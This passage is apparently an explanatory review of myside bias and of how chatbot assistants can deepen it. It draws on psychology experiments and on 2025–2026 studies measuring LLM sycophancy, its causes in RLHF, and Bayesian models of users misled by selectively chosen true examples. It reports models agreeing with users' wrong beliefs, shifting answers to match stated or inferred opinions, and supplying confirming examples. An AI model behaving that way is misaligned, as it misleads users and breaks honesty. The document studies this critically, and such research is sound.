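# Language models as one-sided argument generators, and the consider-the-opposite remedy

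## Myside bias and why an assistant might strengthen it

Someone who thinks their city should make its buses free asks an AI assistant, a chatbot built on a large language model, for arguments in favour. It gives ten, including that free travel helps people on low incomes, that boarding is quicker when drivers take no fares, and that free buses replace some car journeys. The arguments may all be true and fairly put, but the reply doesn't mention what the city would have to cut to replace the fare money, or whether riders would prefer more frequent buses to free ones, because the user didn't ask about that.

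The user already leaned towards the policy and now has ten more reasons to support it. The question of whether exchanges like this make people more one-sided connects old psychology research on how people argue for what they already believe with much newer research on how language models respond to users' opinions.

*Myside bias* is the tendency to find, produce and favour arguments for the position one already holds. It is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice or interpret evidence in ways that fit an existing belief. *Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) is a 1986 project report from Harvard's school of education that was not published until 2019. The journal's editor suggests in a note that it may contain the first use of the term "myside bias".

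The term covers three kinds of behaviour that need not occur together. People may search one-sidedly. Mercier's 2016 review article, *The Argumentative Theory*, describes an experiment in which participants guessed which of two paintings other people would prefer, then chose reviews to read by their titles. They tended to choose reviews that seemed to favour the painting they had picked. People may also produce arguments one-sidedly, writing down reasons for their view and few against it. And they may judge their own side leniently. In Wolfe and Kurby's *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness* (2016), the same participants rated informal arguments as sounder when they believed the claim than when they did not. In the bus request, the user searches one-sidedly by asking only for arguments on their side, the assistant produces those arguments for them, and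 the user then judges ten arguments whose conclusion they already accept.

### Counting arguments for and against

Most of the evidence concerns the arguments people produce, because these are easy to count. Perkins gave people a current question that they could argue both ways from common knowledge, such as school funding or a freeze on nuclear weapons. Participants gave a quick yes or no, then wrote down every point they thought of, even points that might not matter in the end. The instructions avoided the word "argument", which sounds like a quarrel. Judges working independently then counted the arguments on the writer's own side (myside, *M*) and on the other (otherside, *O*). The share *M*/(*M* + *O*) is 0.5 for a text with equal numbers of each and 1 for a text with nothing on the other side, such as the ten-point bus reply.

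In one of these experiments, twenty high-school students wrote an average of 3.45 myside arguments and 0.73 otherside arguments, a myside share of 0.83. An interviewer then pressed them for more, using only general prompts that gave no hints about the issue. The students added an average of 3.8 arguments for their own side and 4.9 for the other, which brought the totals close to even. So they had known the opposing arguments, or could work them out, but had not written them down. Some of the added arguments were also among the strongest. When the students chose their two best arguments for each side, an average of 1.55 of the two opposing arguments had come after prompting, compared with only 0.38 of the two supporting ones, which suggests that people think of the best reasons for their own view without prompting.

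All this changed their beliefs much less. Three of the 20 reversed their position. Among those who kept it, five changed their confidence, and four of them became more confident. The sample was tiny and had no comparison group, but the result suggests that the balance of arguments on a page and a person's opinion should be measured separately.

A plain request also helped, though less. Another 20 students answered one question, were told to give as many reasons as possible on both sides, and then answered a second. Otherside arguments rose from 0.8 to 2.0, while myside arguments fell from 3.1 to 2.5, a drop that could be chance. Perkins tested 33 pupils before and after two semesters of an ordinary debate class that stressed attention to both sides. Afterwards they gave one more argument for their own side but no more for the other. A four-week course in which pupils practised generating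 reasons against their own position raised the otherside count from 1.2 to 2.3.

Wolfe and Britt (2008), in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, objected to measuring bias by counting the reasons on each side. An essay exists to advance a position, so it naturally contains more reasons for that position than against it, and they doubted that this is bias. Their stricter criterion is that the essay never mentions the other side, even to rebut it. Professionals rarely write such essays. In their earlier survey of published opinion writing, every *USA Today* editorial they sampled mentioned the other side, usually to rebut it.

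Students often write one-sided essays. Wolfe and Britt asked 86 undergraduates to write about a proposed two-year mathematics requirement, which nearly all of them disliked. Each student could take notes and read 16 short web pages, eight for the proposal and eight against. The experimenters assigned half the students to argue for it and half against, telling some their side before the reading and others after. They also told half the students to read as much or as little as they wished, and the other half to read until they had a balanced understanding. Overall, 40% of the essays left out the other side entirely. The share was 50% among students told to read as they wished and 27.5% among those told to seek a balanced understanding.

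The design also shows that the omission happened after the search. All but one student opened at least one opposing page, and students who knew their side in advance still opened more than six of the eight. Personal conviction does not explain the omission, because students defending the hated requirement left out the other side about as often as those attacking it. The notes predicted the essays better. Of the students whose notes held nothing from the other side, 79% wrote a one-sided essay, compared with 35% of the rest. Many apparently read both sides for material that supported their own. Wolfe and Britt attribute this to a mistaken idea of what a good argument is, and students who wrote one-sided essays were about twice as likely as the others to define a good argument in terms of facts.

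The balanced instruction cut one-sided essays from 56% to 11% among students arguing the side they agreed with, but had no effect among those assigned the unpopular side. In a second experiment, 84 students had the pro and con texts in front of them as they wrote. A short lesson urging students to address the opposition had no measurable effect, and about a third of the essays were still one-sided. This is a little discouraging for an assistant, because having the opposing arguments at hand, or even having read them, does not ensure that people use them.

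### Whether intelligence protects against it

Intelligence does not appear to protect people from myside bias. Perkins gave his participants a short vocabulary test as a stand-in for IQ. In the group of 20, scores correlated with the number of myside arguments (*r* = 0.53) but not with the number of otherside arguments (*r* = −0.18, indistinguishable from zero). A reanalysis of 99 college and graduate students found a weaker version of the same pattern (*r* = 0.37 and −0.08). Perkins interpreted these results as showing that able people "invested their intelligence in buttressing their own case". In a further sample of 36 high-school pupils, however, neither correlation was significant, which he could not explain.

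Toplak and Stanovich (2003), in *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task*, asked 112 undergraduates for arguments both for and against their own position on three issues. The students gave more arguments for their own side on every issue, even though they had been asked for both. The size of this gap was unrelated to cognitive ability. This is consistent with Perkins's claim that intelligence offers no protection against myside bias, but it does not support his stronger suggestion that more intelligent people are more one-sided. Perkins mostly let people decide whether to mention the other side, which may affect the comparison.

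In 2003, Toplak and Stanovich found that myside bias shrank with each year of university, even after they adjusted for ability and age. Perkins's earlier surveys had found almost no benefit from schooling, about a tenth of an argument per year. The 2003 study compared students in different years, so it cannot separate the effect of university teaching from differences in which students stay on.

The bias also varies within a person. Perkins recruited 39 adults facing a hard personal decision, such as one about a job or a marriage. Their myside share was 0.71 on the nuclear freeze but 0.56 on their own dilemma, which was not statistically different from an even split. He had selected people who were already torn, so the result can't be generalized to all personal decisions, but it suggests that people argue more one-sidedly when they have already made up their minds.

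### Why people argue for their own side

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for argument between people. Their explanation treats myside bias as a useful feature of reasoning, whereas the usual view, that people reason to correct their own intuitions, makes it a malfunction. Listeners need some protection against being misled, so they do not take everything on trust. A speaker who gives reasons can still get a true message across, and a listener who can weigh those reasons can accept it safely.

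If reasoning is for convincing others and evaluating their arguments, people should produce arguments differently from how they judge them. A speaker trying to convince someone has no use for the other side's case. The speaker can also be lazy, because any claim invites dozens of possible objections, and waiting to see which one the listener raises takes less effort than preparing for them all. The listener, by contrast, should be demanding enough to reject weak arguments and objective enough to accept strong ones. When two such people disagree, each supplies the scrutiny that the other leaves out.

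The most striking evidence comes from the selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. About 10% of people solve it alone. In groups that discussed it, the figure reached 80%. Transcripts show that members mostly changed their answers after someone had shown them why they were wrong, rather than deferring to whoever seemed cleverest. However, the puzzle has a provably right answer, unlike a policy question such as whether bus travel should be free. Mercier and Sperber describe results across all types of group tasks as very mixed, and Mercier's later review reports smaller gains on less clear-cut problems such as medical diagnosis and forecasting.

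The theory also predicts that discussion can go wrong when everyone in the group already agrees. Each member argues for the shared view, nobody challenges the arguments, and opinions can harden. Mercier adds that listeners evaluate an argument most critically when it challenges what they believe. This partly reconciles the theory's claim that listeners are objective with Wolfe and Kurby's results, in which they were lenient, because people have little reason to scrutinize an argument for a conclusion they welcome.

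### Two hypotheses about the assistant

The theory suggests that an assistant that argues the bus user's side could remove a source of correction. A colleague who heard the same idea would have objected sooner or later, and the user would have had to answer the objection or concede. Talking to the assistant is more like talking with people who already agree. Mercier and Sperber wrote about human groups, so extending their theory to chatbots is a conjecture that needs its own tests. The worry also applies only if the assistant replaces a conversation with a sceptical colleague, rather than time the user would have spent thinking alone on the way home.

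A rival hypothesis is that the arguments themselves cause the effect, because the assistant supplies reasons the user would never have thought of. Perkins's students gave about seven arguments for their own side after an interviewer had pushed them hard, while the assistant gives ten in seconds. Research on group polarisation, in which like-minded groups drift towards more extreme views, has long pointed to new supporting arguments as a cause. Perkins's students seldom counted the extra supporting reasons among their best, which is some evidence against this hypothesis. But they had thought of those reasons themselves, and a model can draw on far more than one person remembers.

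The hypotheses are compatible but make different predictions. If opinions harden because no partner is there to object, a list of familiar reasons should harden them too, and a good objection should soften them. If they harden because the user learns new reasons, the effect should grow with how many of the ten reasons are new to the user. Some of that added confidence might be justified, since learning a good reason for a view is grounds for holding it more firmly, provided the user remembers having asked for only one side.

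A chatbot can also give users new reasons from the side they neglected. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people write an essay on whether a town should accept a polluting company's settlement offer. Among those given ample time (30 minutes), people who got a chatbot only for the last third wrote more balanced essays than people who had none, with about as many arguments. But the chatbot had source documents from both sides, and the instructions asked for a reasoned decision rather than a defence of a prior view, so the setting favoured balance much more than the bus request did. They also scored balance as the absolute difference between the numbers of pro and con arguments, regardless of what the writer believed at the start.

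### The user's slant and the model's slant

Models also tend to agree with or validate users when this is not warranted, even if the users have not asked for agreement. Researchers call this sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) collects measurements from 2025, on models that newer ones have since replaced. In one set of tests, when the user simply said they believed a wrong answer, the model agreed 63.7% of the time on average across seven model families, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

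The ten bus arguments are not sycophantic in this sense, because the user asked for one side and got it. It would be sycophancy if the user had asked whether buses should be free, mentioned being in favour, and received a more positive answer for that reason. The two replies could look nearly identical, but the difference matters for remedies. Even if a developer trained all unwarranted agreement out of a model, the bus user would still get ten arguments for free buses and none against.

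Batista and Griffiths also contrast chatbots with search engines. A slanted search query filters pages that already exist, while a model writes new text to fit the request, so the supply of supporting material no longer depends on what people have published.

In both bus cases the slant comes from the user. Batista and Griffiths give the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter; the chatbot is likely to say yes either way. A model can also have a slant of its own and favor free buses whoever asks. Replies that follow each user's view push supporters and opponents further apart, whereas a model with a fixed preference pulls both groups the same way. For opponents, such a model is the disagreeing partner that the argumentative theory recommends. An experiment that shows everyone the same persuasive text therefore measures the effect of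 that text. To find out whether an assistant strengthens myside bias, researchers have to record each person's opinion beforehand and see whether the replies, and then the person's opinions, move further in that direction.

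## How a user's wording produces a one-sided reply

The bus user could get a one-sided reply in at least four ways. They could ask for arguments in favour of free buses. They could mention that they support free buses and then ask whether free buses are a good idea. They could ask a leading question, such as "Free buses are a good idea, right?" Or they could talk about local politics without giving an opinion on buses, and the model could infer one. People's queries tend to lean towards what they already believe, so none of these is likely to be rare. Researchers have tested all four, though mostly by checking whether the model agrees with the user, which is easier to score than what it leaves out.

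### Asking for one side and mentioning a belief

*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) compares the first two. It uses two opposing statements of belief on each of ten topics, such as "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified" and the same sentence with "unjustified". Each statement has a "believe" and a "think" version, and each version has four endings, which makes 160 prompts.

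Two of the endings were explicit: one asked the model to focus on reasons and evidence that support the user's view, the other on those that challenge it, and both then asked whether the view was right. The other two were implicit. One asked only whether the belief was true, and the other only whether its opposite was. Every prompt asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation. The researchers ran each prompt ten times on six models, three of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for 14,400 responses.

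A response to an explicit prompt counts as obedient if it takes the side the user requested. A response to an implicit prompt counts as aligned if it agrees with the user's belief. A model that ignored the framing would score 0.5 on both measures, even if it had firm views. Suppose it always answers that gravity makes objects fall. That answer is obedient when a believer in gravity asks for support and disobedient when the same person asks for a challenge. On implicit prompts, the model agrees with everyone who believes in gravity and disagrees with everyone who denies it, so its alignment is 1 for the first group, 0 for the second and 0.5 overall.

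These are the rates Adas and colleagues report for each model, at the higher reasoning setting where there was a choice. A balanced reply did not commit to yes or no.

| Model | Obedient (explicit) | Balanced (explicit) | Aligned (implicit) | Balanced (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.836 | 0.024 | 0.503 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.806 | 0.018 | 0.543 | 0.022 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.565 | 0.000 |
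| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.725 | 0.000 | 0.473 | 0.000 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.675 | 0.000 | 0.510 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.586 | 0.017 | 0.515 | 0.001 |

The same responses, divided by topic:

| Topic | Obedient (explicit) | Balanced (explicit) | Aligned (implicit) | Balanced (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Revolution | 0.844 | 0.006 | 0.427 | 0.002 |
| Freedom of speech | 0.806 | 0.002 | 0.561 | 0.000 |
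| Abortion | 0.785 | 0.027 | 0.508 | 0.096 |
| World War II | 0.767 | 0.000 | 0.565 | 0.002 |
| Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.490 | 0.000 |
| Philosophy | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.530 | 0.000 |
| Physics | 0.680 | 0.000 | 0.481 | 0.000 |
| LGBT rights | 0.631 | 0.058 | 0.564 | 0.050 |
| Biology | 0.629 | 0.000 | 0.519 | 0.000 |
| Climate change | 0.627 | 0.000 | 0.540 | 0.000 |

With an explicit request, obedience was significantly above 0.5 for every model when all topics were combined, and for every topic when all models were combined, even the three school-textbook facts. The passing mention had much less effect. Obedience was significantly above 0.5 only for Qwen and GPT-5 Nano among the models, and only for freedom of speech, World War II, LGBT rights and, barely, climate change among the topics. The paper's discussion also lists Claude, but its figures don't support that. Even these results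 for the passing mention are slightly overstated, because the test treats ten runs of the same prompt as independent observations.

The effect was small for climate change. The models agreed every time with users who believed that humans are its main cause, and 7.9% of the time with users who believed the opposite. So a user's stated belief seldom changed a model's position.

On topics where models often declined to choose, however, the alignment rate understates the slant because balanced replies count in the total. The rate for abortion was 0.508, close to an even split, but only 0.396 of the responses contradicted the user. Among responses that answered yes or no, 56% sided with the user.

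More reasoning effort made no systematic difference to either measure. The sample explanations suggest this may be because a model can use its reasoning to find whichever facts suit the request. When asked to challenge the belief that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, one model gave the example of a triangle on a globe, which can have three right angles. When asked to support a user who thought that gravity does not make objects fall, another agreed, cited Einstein's account of gravity as curved spacetime, and then brought up fringe "electric universe" theories.

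Forcing a yes or no makes scoring simple, and the results show that wording can change a model's verdict. They are much weaker evidence about brainstorming, because the bus user's ten arguments contain no verdict, and a yes followed by three objections scores the same as a yes followed by none. A model that listed the challenges it was asked for and then still answered truthfully would count as disobedient, so the obedience rates probably understate how readily models supply one-sided reasons. The format also discourages balanced replies, so the near-zero rates in the tables don't measure how often a model volunteers the other side when it can write freely.

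A more direct measure would count the points for and against in open-ended replies, as Perkins did with his students' arguments, and calculate the myside share. Adas and colleagues did not do this, though they note that explanations on opinion topics often disregarded opposing views.

### Leading questions

A question can also signal the answer the user hopes for. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing between job offers. Each decision had two defensible options, and Parikh asked about both, so a model's preference for one cancels out.

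The models said yes 48% of the time on average when asked "Is Luna the better choice?" That fell to 41% with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and rose to 68% with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" Of the 106 models, 103 agreed more often with the "maybe" wording than with the "right?" wording. Older models tended to agree slightly more when the user added "right?", but newer releases in five of six model families agreed less. Adding "right?" raised agreement by 7 percentage points in Claude 3 Haiku and lowered it by 39 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5.

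This apparent progress against sycophancy depends heavily on the phrase. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6-Luna (the shared name is a coincidence) agreed 28 points less when the user asked the "right?" question and 48 points more when the user had settled on an answer. Parikh suggests that if developers trained models against requests of roughly this form, a test that always used the same form would make the problem look solved even though the models remained sycophantic under other wordings.

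The 24-point effect is much larger than the few points that Adas and colleagues found for a stated belief. The most likely explanation is the choice of questions. There are no strong grounds for preferring Luna to Willow as a cat's name, but there are for an answer about DNA or climate change. The question of free buses probably falls in between.

The social setting of a prompt also affects how often a model agrees with the user. In one experiment in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with the user on contested topics 93% of the time when the prompt was framed as a casual chat with a friend, 5% under a neutral framing and 2% under an expert one. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) criticises the common practice of summarising a model's sycophancy as a single "flip rate", the share of answers that change under pressure. When results vary this much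 between phrasings, a single rate mostly reflects the phrasing the researchers chose.

### Views inferred over several turns

For *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues used a separate language model to simulate partisans talking to ChatGPT (GPT-4o, already an old model) and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The simulated partisans ranged from far left to far right and varied across three tones of voice. They argued for their positions but never stated their ideology. The paper reports that the chatbots converged on the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations.

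That range needs careful interpretation because the simulated partisan decided when it had won the chatbot over, and some of the positions were easy to agree with. For example, a chatbot with fixed, consistent opinions could agree both with the far-right persona that people have a right to question official medical claims and with the mainstream liberal persona that medical professionals and regulators should determine vaccine safety.

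The follow-up questions are better evidence because every persona got the same ones. After the conversations, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election. ChatGPT gave the far-right personas a plain no about 60–70% of the time, compared with more than 85% for centrists and liberals. In its other replies, it typically acknowledged "concerns" before stating that investigations had found no evidence. Answers to open-ended questions about the cause of global warming and the harms of vaccines differed little or not at all between personas. The inferred politics did affect book recommendations, especially Grok's, which favoured conservative authors for conservative personas and almost never included them for far-left ones.

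Bisbee and colleagues consider their controlled results an upper limit because real users express their politics less clearly. So they also examined 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with older ChatGPT models. They scored the user's and the chatbot's vocabulary from −1 for wholly liberal terms ("undocumented worker") to +1 for wholly conservative ones ("illegal immigrant"). A one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in the chatbot's. Repeating someone's vocabulary is a weak form of agreement, but it happened even in brief exchanges.

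Neither analysis cleanly separates a model's own opinions from its agreement with the user. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) designed a test to do that in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*. The model discussed each of 38 claims in five-turn conversations, in Brazilian Portuguese, with simulated users who supported the claim, opposed it or were undecided. They classified the model as sycophantic on a claim if it sided with both the supporter and the opponent, and as having a position if its verdict stayed broadly the same regardless of the user's view.

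The median sycophancy rate across 13 models was 50% when users kept asking for the model's opinion and 79% when they argued their side without ever asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 21% to 87%. In the debates, Claude Haiku 4.5 was sycophantic on only 8% of claims and Llama 4 Maverick on 95%, so sycophancy is not inevitable in language models.

The debate figure may be partly an artefact. The judge, also a language model, checked whether the final reply conceded the user's arguments, and a model can reasonably concede a good point in a debate it was not asked to settle. The arguments might also have been persuasive. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) placed short lists of arguments for one side before 30 polemical questions, without attributing them to the user. In one setting, gpt-oss-120b's yes answers rose from 13%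 to 60%. Replacing the arguments with ones from other questions weakened the effect, and Cisneros-Velarde concludes that the content of the arguments causes it, not sycophancy. But this test does not rule out sycophancy, because replacing the arguments with irrelevant ones also removes any hint about which answer the user would like.

### Why models follow the user

The simplest cause is that developers train models to follow instructions. This almost entirely explains the ten bus arguments, and it explains much of the obedience that Adas and colleagues measured. It explains less well why a model agrees more with a user who has merely chosen a cat's name.

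Researchers usually attribute language models' tendency to side with the user to training on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce replies that score well. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants in 2023 and showed, from existing rating data, that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views.

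Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference makes the trained model more agreeable. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by exp(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's score and *β* the strength of the training, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the untrained model agrees with the user with probability *p*, training raises that probability by

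*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*Z*

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average values of exp(*βr*) among agreeing and non-agreeing replies, and *Z* is the average over all replies. With light training, agreement increases if agreeing replies score higher on average. With heavy training, a few agreeable replies with extremely high scores can be enough, even if the average favours correcting the user.

The effect is largest when the model is equally likely to agree or not, because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose that agreeing replies score 1, the rest score 0, and *β* is 1. A model that agreed half the time before training would agree 73% of the time afterwards, while one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%. This fits the contrast between cat names and climate change quite well, although other explanations would too. The same arithmetic applies to any feature of a reply, so training would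 also make replies omit objections more often if raters prefer lists of arguments without them, though whether they do is a separate empirical question.

Ratings cannot be the whole explanation. Parikh also tested open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of a stated preference rose from 19 to 42 points at the stage that trains on pairs of better and worse replies. That increase supports the ratings account, but the 19-point effect existed before that stage.

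A third possible cause is that a language model produces a plausible continuation of the text so far, and in ordinary text a statement of belief and a request for support tend to precede agreement. Adas and colleagues favour a similar explanation. One of Cisneros-Velarde's comparisons partly tests this. Three of five models were more likely to answer "I agree" to the direct question when the prompt recorded that the model had already agreed with each argument in turn than when it presented the same arguments in a block. The other two were less likely to, so the comparison offers weak support at best. The three causes also overlap, since raters presumably reward replies that follow instructions and fit the conversation.

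### When a one-sided reply is a fault

Bisbee and colleagues removed chats in which the user had asked for a particular perspective, because they considered writing a persuasive essay on request to be instruction-following. Adas and colleagues call a similar response to a request "manipulation". Both labels are defensible, because the prompts in the second study made two requests at once. They asked for supporting reasons, which a model does nothing wrong by supplying, and they also asked a question of fact or judgement, which the model should not answer differently to suit the first request. A good reply to the gravity sceptic would give the best case for their view, however weak, and still say that gravity makes objects fall.

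Changing the user's apparent opinion while keeping the question the same tests whether a stated belief, a leading question or inferred politics has skewed the reply. If the assessment of free buses changes, and the user has added no new evidence or relevant circumstances, the model is at fault. The test doesn't work for a request for arguments in favour, because a request for arguments against should produce the opposite list.

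Whether that list is a fault depends on what the user wants it for. A councillor preparing a speech, who will hear the objections during the debate anyway, has what they need. A resident making up their mind may mistake the same ten points for an overview of the subject. Their requests can be identical, and the model often has no other information about their purpose. MIT researchers encountered the same difficulty in a study of 16 million chatbot responses about an election, and they describe a trade-off between responding helpfully to a user's direction and staying neutral (covered in Fortune, 2025).

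## How selected true facts mislead even a careful reasoner

A resident who reads ten true arguments in favor of free buses and takes them for an overview of the policy may still have reasoned well from them. If the ten were a fair sample of everything there is to say about the policy, they would be good grounds for supporting it. The resident's mistake is about where the arguments came from. Two papers from February 2026 use probability theory to work out how far this mistake can mislead someone who otherwise reasons perfectly.

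Both papers assume that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A person starts with some odds between two hypotheses and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, which is how many times as probable the evidence is under one hypothesis as under the other. Someone who starts at even odds and sees a fact that is 1.5 times as probable under one hypothesis should give that hypothesis a probability of 60%.

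### Evidence made to fit the user's hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths consider an assistant that draws its examples from the user's stated hypothesis, while the user believes they are drawn from the world. They conclude that this user grows more confident without getting closer to the truth.

The lack of progress shows up in the average belief. Let *p*(*h*) be the user's probability for a hypothesis *h*, and suppose the user voices each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so that someone who is 30% sure of *h* voices it 30% of the time. The assistant then picks an example *d* with whatever probability the voiced hypothesis gives it. Taking all the hypotheses the user might voice together, *d* turns up with probability

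*p*(*d*) = Σ *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*), summed over every *h*

which is exactly how often the user expected to see it. By Bayes' rule, the user's belief in *h* after seeing *d* is *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*). Averaged over the examples that might turn up, this comes to

Σ *p*(*d*) × *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*) = *p*(*h*) × Σ *p*(*d* | *h*) = *p*(*h*), summed over every *d*

because the probabilities of all possible examples add up to 1. A thousand users who were each 30% sure of something would still average 30% afterwards. The truth appears nowhere in the calculation, so the result is the same whether *h* is true or false.

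Individual users' beliefs do change. Suppose a user keeps voicing the same hypothesis, *h*\*. Each example changes the logarithm of the odds for *h*\* over a rival *h* by log [*p*(*d* | *h*\*) / *p*(*d* | *h*)]. When the examples come from *h*\*, the average change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the predictions of two hypotheses differ. It is positive unless the predictions are identical, so the log-odds rise on average with each round and the user approaches certainty in *h*\*.

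This argument holds the user's hypothesis fixed, but people change their minds during conversations. Confidence grows even when they do. Suppose that in each round the user voices a hypothesis with probability equal to their current belief in it, so that each new example comes from their own current predictions. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) describes this process in a statistical setting unrelated to chatbots, using a theorem that Doob proved in 1949. As long as the hypotheses make different predictions, the user's beliefs still converge on a single hypothesis, and the chance that it will be any particular one equals the probability the user gave it at the start.

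The reason is that a given sequence of examples is equally probable whether the user picks one hypothesis at the outset and sticks to it or picks again every time. For two examples,

*p*(*d*₁) × *p*(*d*₂ | *d*₁) = Σ *p*(*h*) *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*d*₂ | *h*), summed over every *h*

and the same holds for any number. Of the thousand users, about 300 would end up nearly certain of *h* and about 700 nearly certain that it is false, and the average would still be 30%.

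The unchanged average is the more fragile result. It holds only if people voice hypotheses in proportion to their belief, and most people probably voice the one they think likelier. Suppose a user is 60% sure of a hypothesis and always voices it, and a supporting example has probability 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.4 if it is false. The user's belief rises to 69% with probability 0.6 and falls to 50% with probability 0.4, which averages 61.5%. The gain recurs every round, so people drift towards whatever they first favoured. To an observer, this would look just like myside bias, even though the user has updated correctly on every example.

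### Wason's task with a chatbot supplying the examples

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with an adapted version of a classic puzzle. The psychologist Wason published the original in 1960 in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*. The experimenter told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, which they had to work out by proposing other sets of three and hearing whether each one fitted. The rule was any three increasing numbers, but most people thought of a narrower one, such as "increasing by 2". They proposed sets like 6, 8, 10, heard "yes" every time and grew confident. Only six of the 29 participants reached the right rule without announcing a wrong one first.

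Wason took this as a sign that people seek confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that people were following a more general habit, the positive test strategy, of testing cases where they expect the answer to be yes. Whether this works depends on how the guess relates to the rule. Wason deliberately chose a rule for which it fails, "increasing". If the guess is "increasing by 2", every positive test gets a yes, and only a set that breaks the guess, such as 2, 4, 7, can expose the error. If the rule were instead "consecutive even numbers", the same guess would be too broad, and only a positive test such as 1, 3, 5 could expose the error.

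Klayman and Ha also describe a version in which the experimenter labeled each set DAX or MED instead of answering yes or no. People made even fewer tests that went against their guess, yet they solved the puzzle much more often. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to find and ran positive tests on each.

In Batista and Griffiths's version, with 557 participants, a chatbot supplied the examples and the rule was that all three numbers are even. Of the people who saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. The figure was 14.1% when the chatbot picked examples against the participant's guess, 11.8% when it was agreeable, 8.4% when it was told to confirm the guess, and 5.9% in the default condition, which used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions. Between the first and third rounds, confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming group and 5.4 in the default group, but fell by 20.6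 points in the disconfirming group and 56.8 in the random group.

Having an assistant supply the examples changes what a person can infer from them. Someone who proposes 6, 8, 10 themselves learns nothing from the "yes" about whether the rule is "consecutive even numbers" or just "even numbers", because both predict it. But if they believe the assistant drew 6, 8, 10 at random from the sets that fit the rule, the example is strong evidence for the narrower one. The even numbers up to 100 form 125,000 ordered sets of three, and only 48 of those are consecutive and ascending, so the example is about 2,600 times as probable under the narrow rule. After seeing it once, a perfect reasoner would be almost certain of the narrow rule, which is wrong. Real participants became much less confident in it than this, perhaps because they were fairly confident already and had less room to move, or because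 they doubted that the examples were random.

Several of the group differences are too small to mean much. The agreeable, confirming and default groups are too close to rank, and the gap in discovery between disconfirming examples and the default model is borderline, significant in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one. Batista and Griffiths stress that the default model behaved like the one told to confirm, and the confidence gains did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.159). They also ran equivalence tests, which are used to judge whether a difference is small enough to ignore, but for discovery rates they set that threshold at 11.9 percentage points, which is larger than either group's discovery rate. Drop-out was uneven across the conditions, and the confidence comparison includes only 512 of the 557 people. If people who found the random sets baffling were more likely to leave,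 the 29.5% discovery rate for those sets is too high.

The random examples still worked far better than the others, including those chosen to prove the participant wrong. This is probably because a counterexample can refute one guess without refuting similar ones. If someone guesses "increasing by 2", the set 2, 4, 8 rules that out but still fits "increasing even numbers", the obvious next guess. A random set such as 48, 6, 30 rules out both. On average, examples drawn from the true rule favour it over every rival, whereas examples picked against the user's guess are only sure to count against that guess. An assistant that always argues the opposite, or that must give one counterargument for every argument, is therefore a poor substitute for one that gives a representative sample.

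It is unclear why the default model confirmed people's guesses. The general causes of one-sided replies may all contribute, but models may also favour positive tests themselves. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) had language models play rule-discovery games modelled on Wason's, and models that made a larger share of positive tests were less likely to find the rule. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) also treats positive testing as a bias in language models and tests ways to reduce it, though it acknowledges Klayman and Ha's point that a positive test can sometimes refute a guess. A model that looks for confirming cases when solving its own puzzle might well offer them to a user, but neither benchmark tests that.

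### A chatbot that states only truths

The examples in the number puzzle were all true, in that they fitted the rule. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask how much it protects the user if a chatbot's statements are true. Their model runs over many rounds because they wanted to explain reports of people who became certain of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots.

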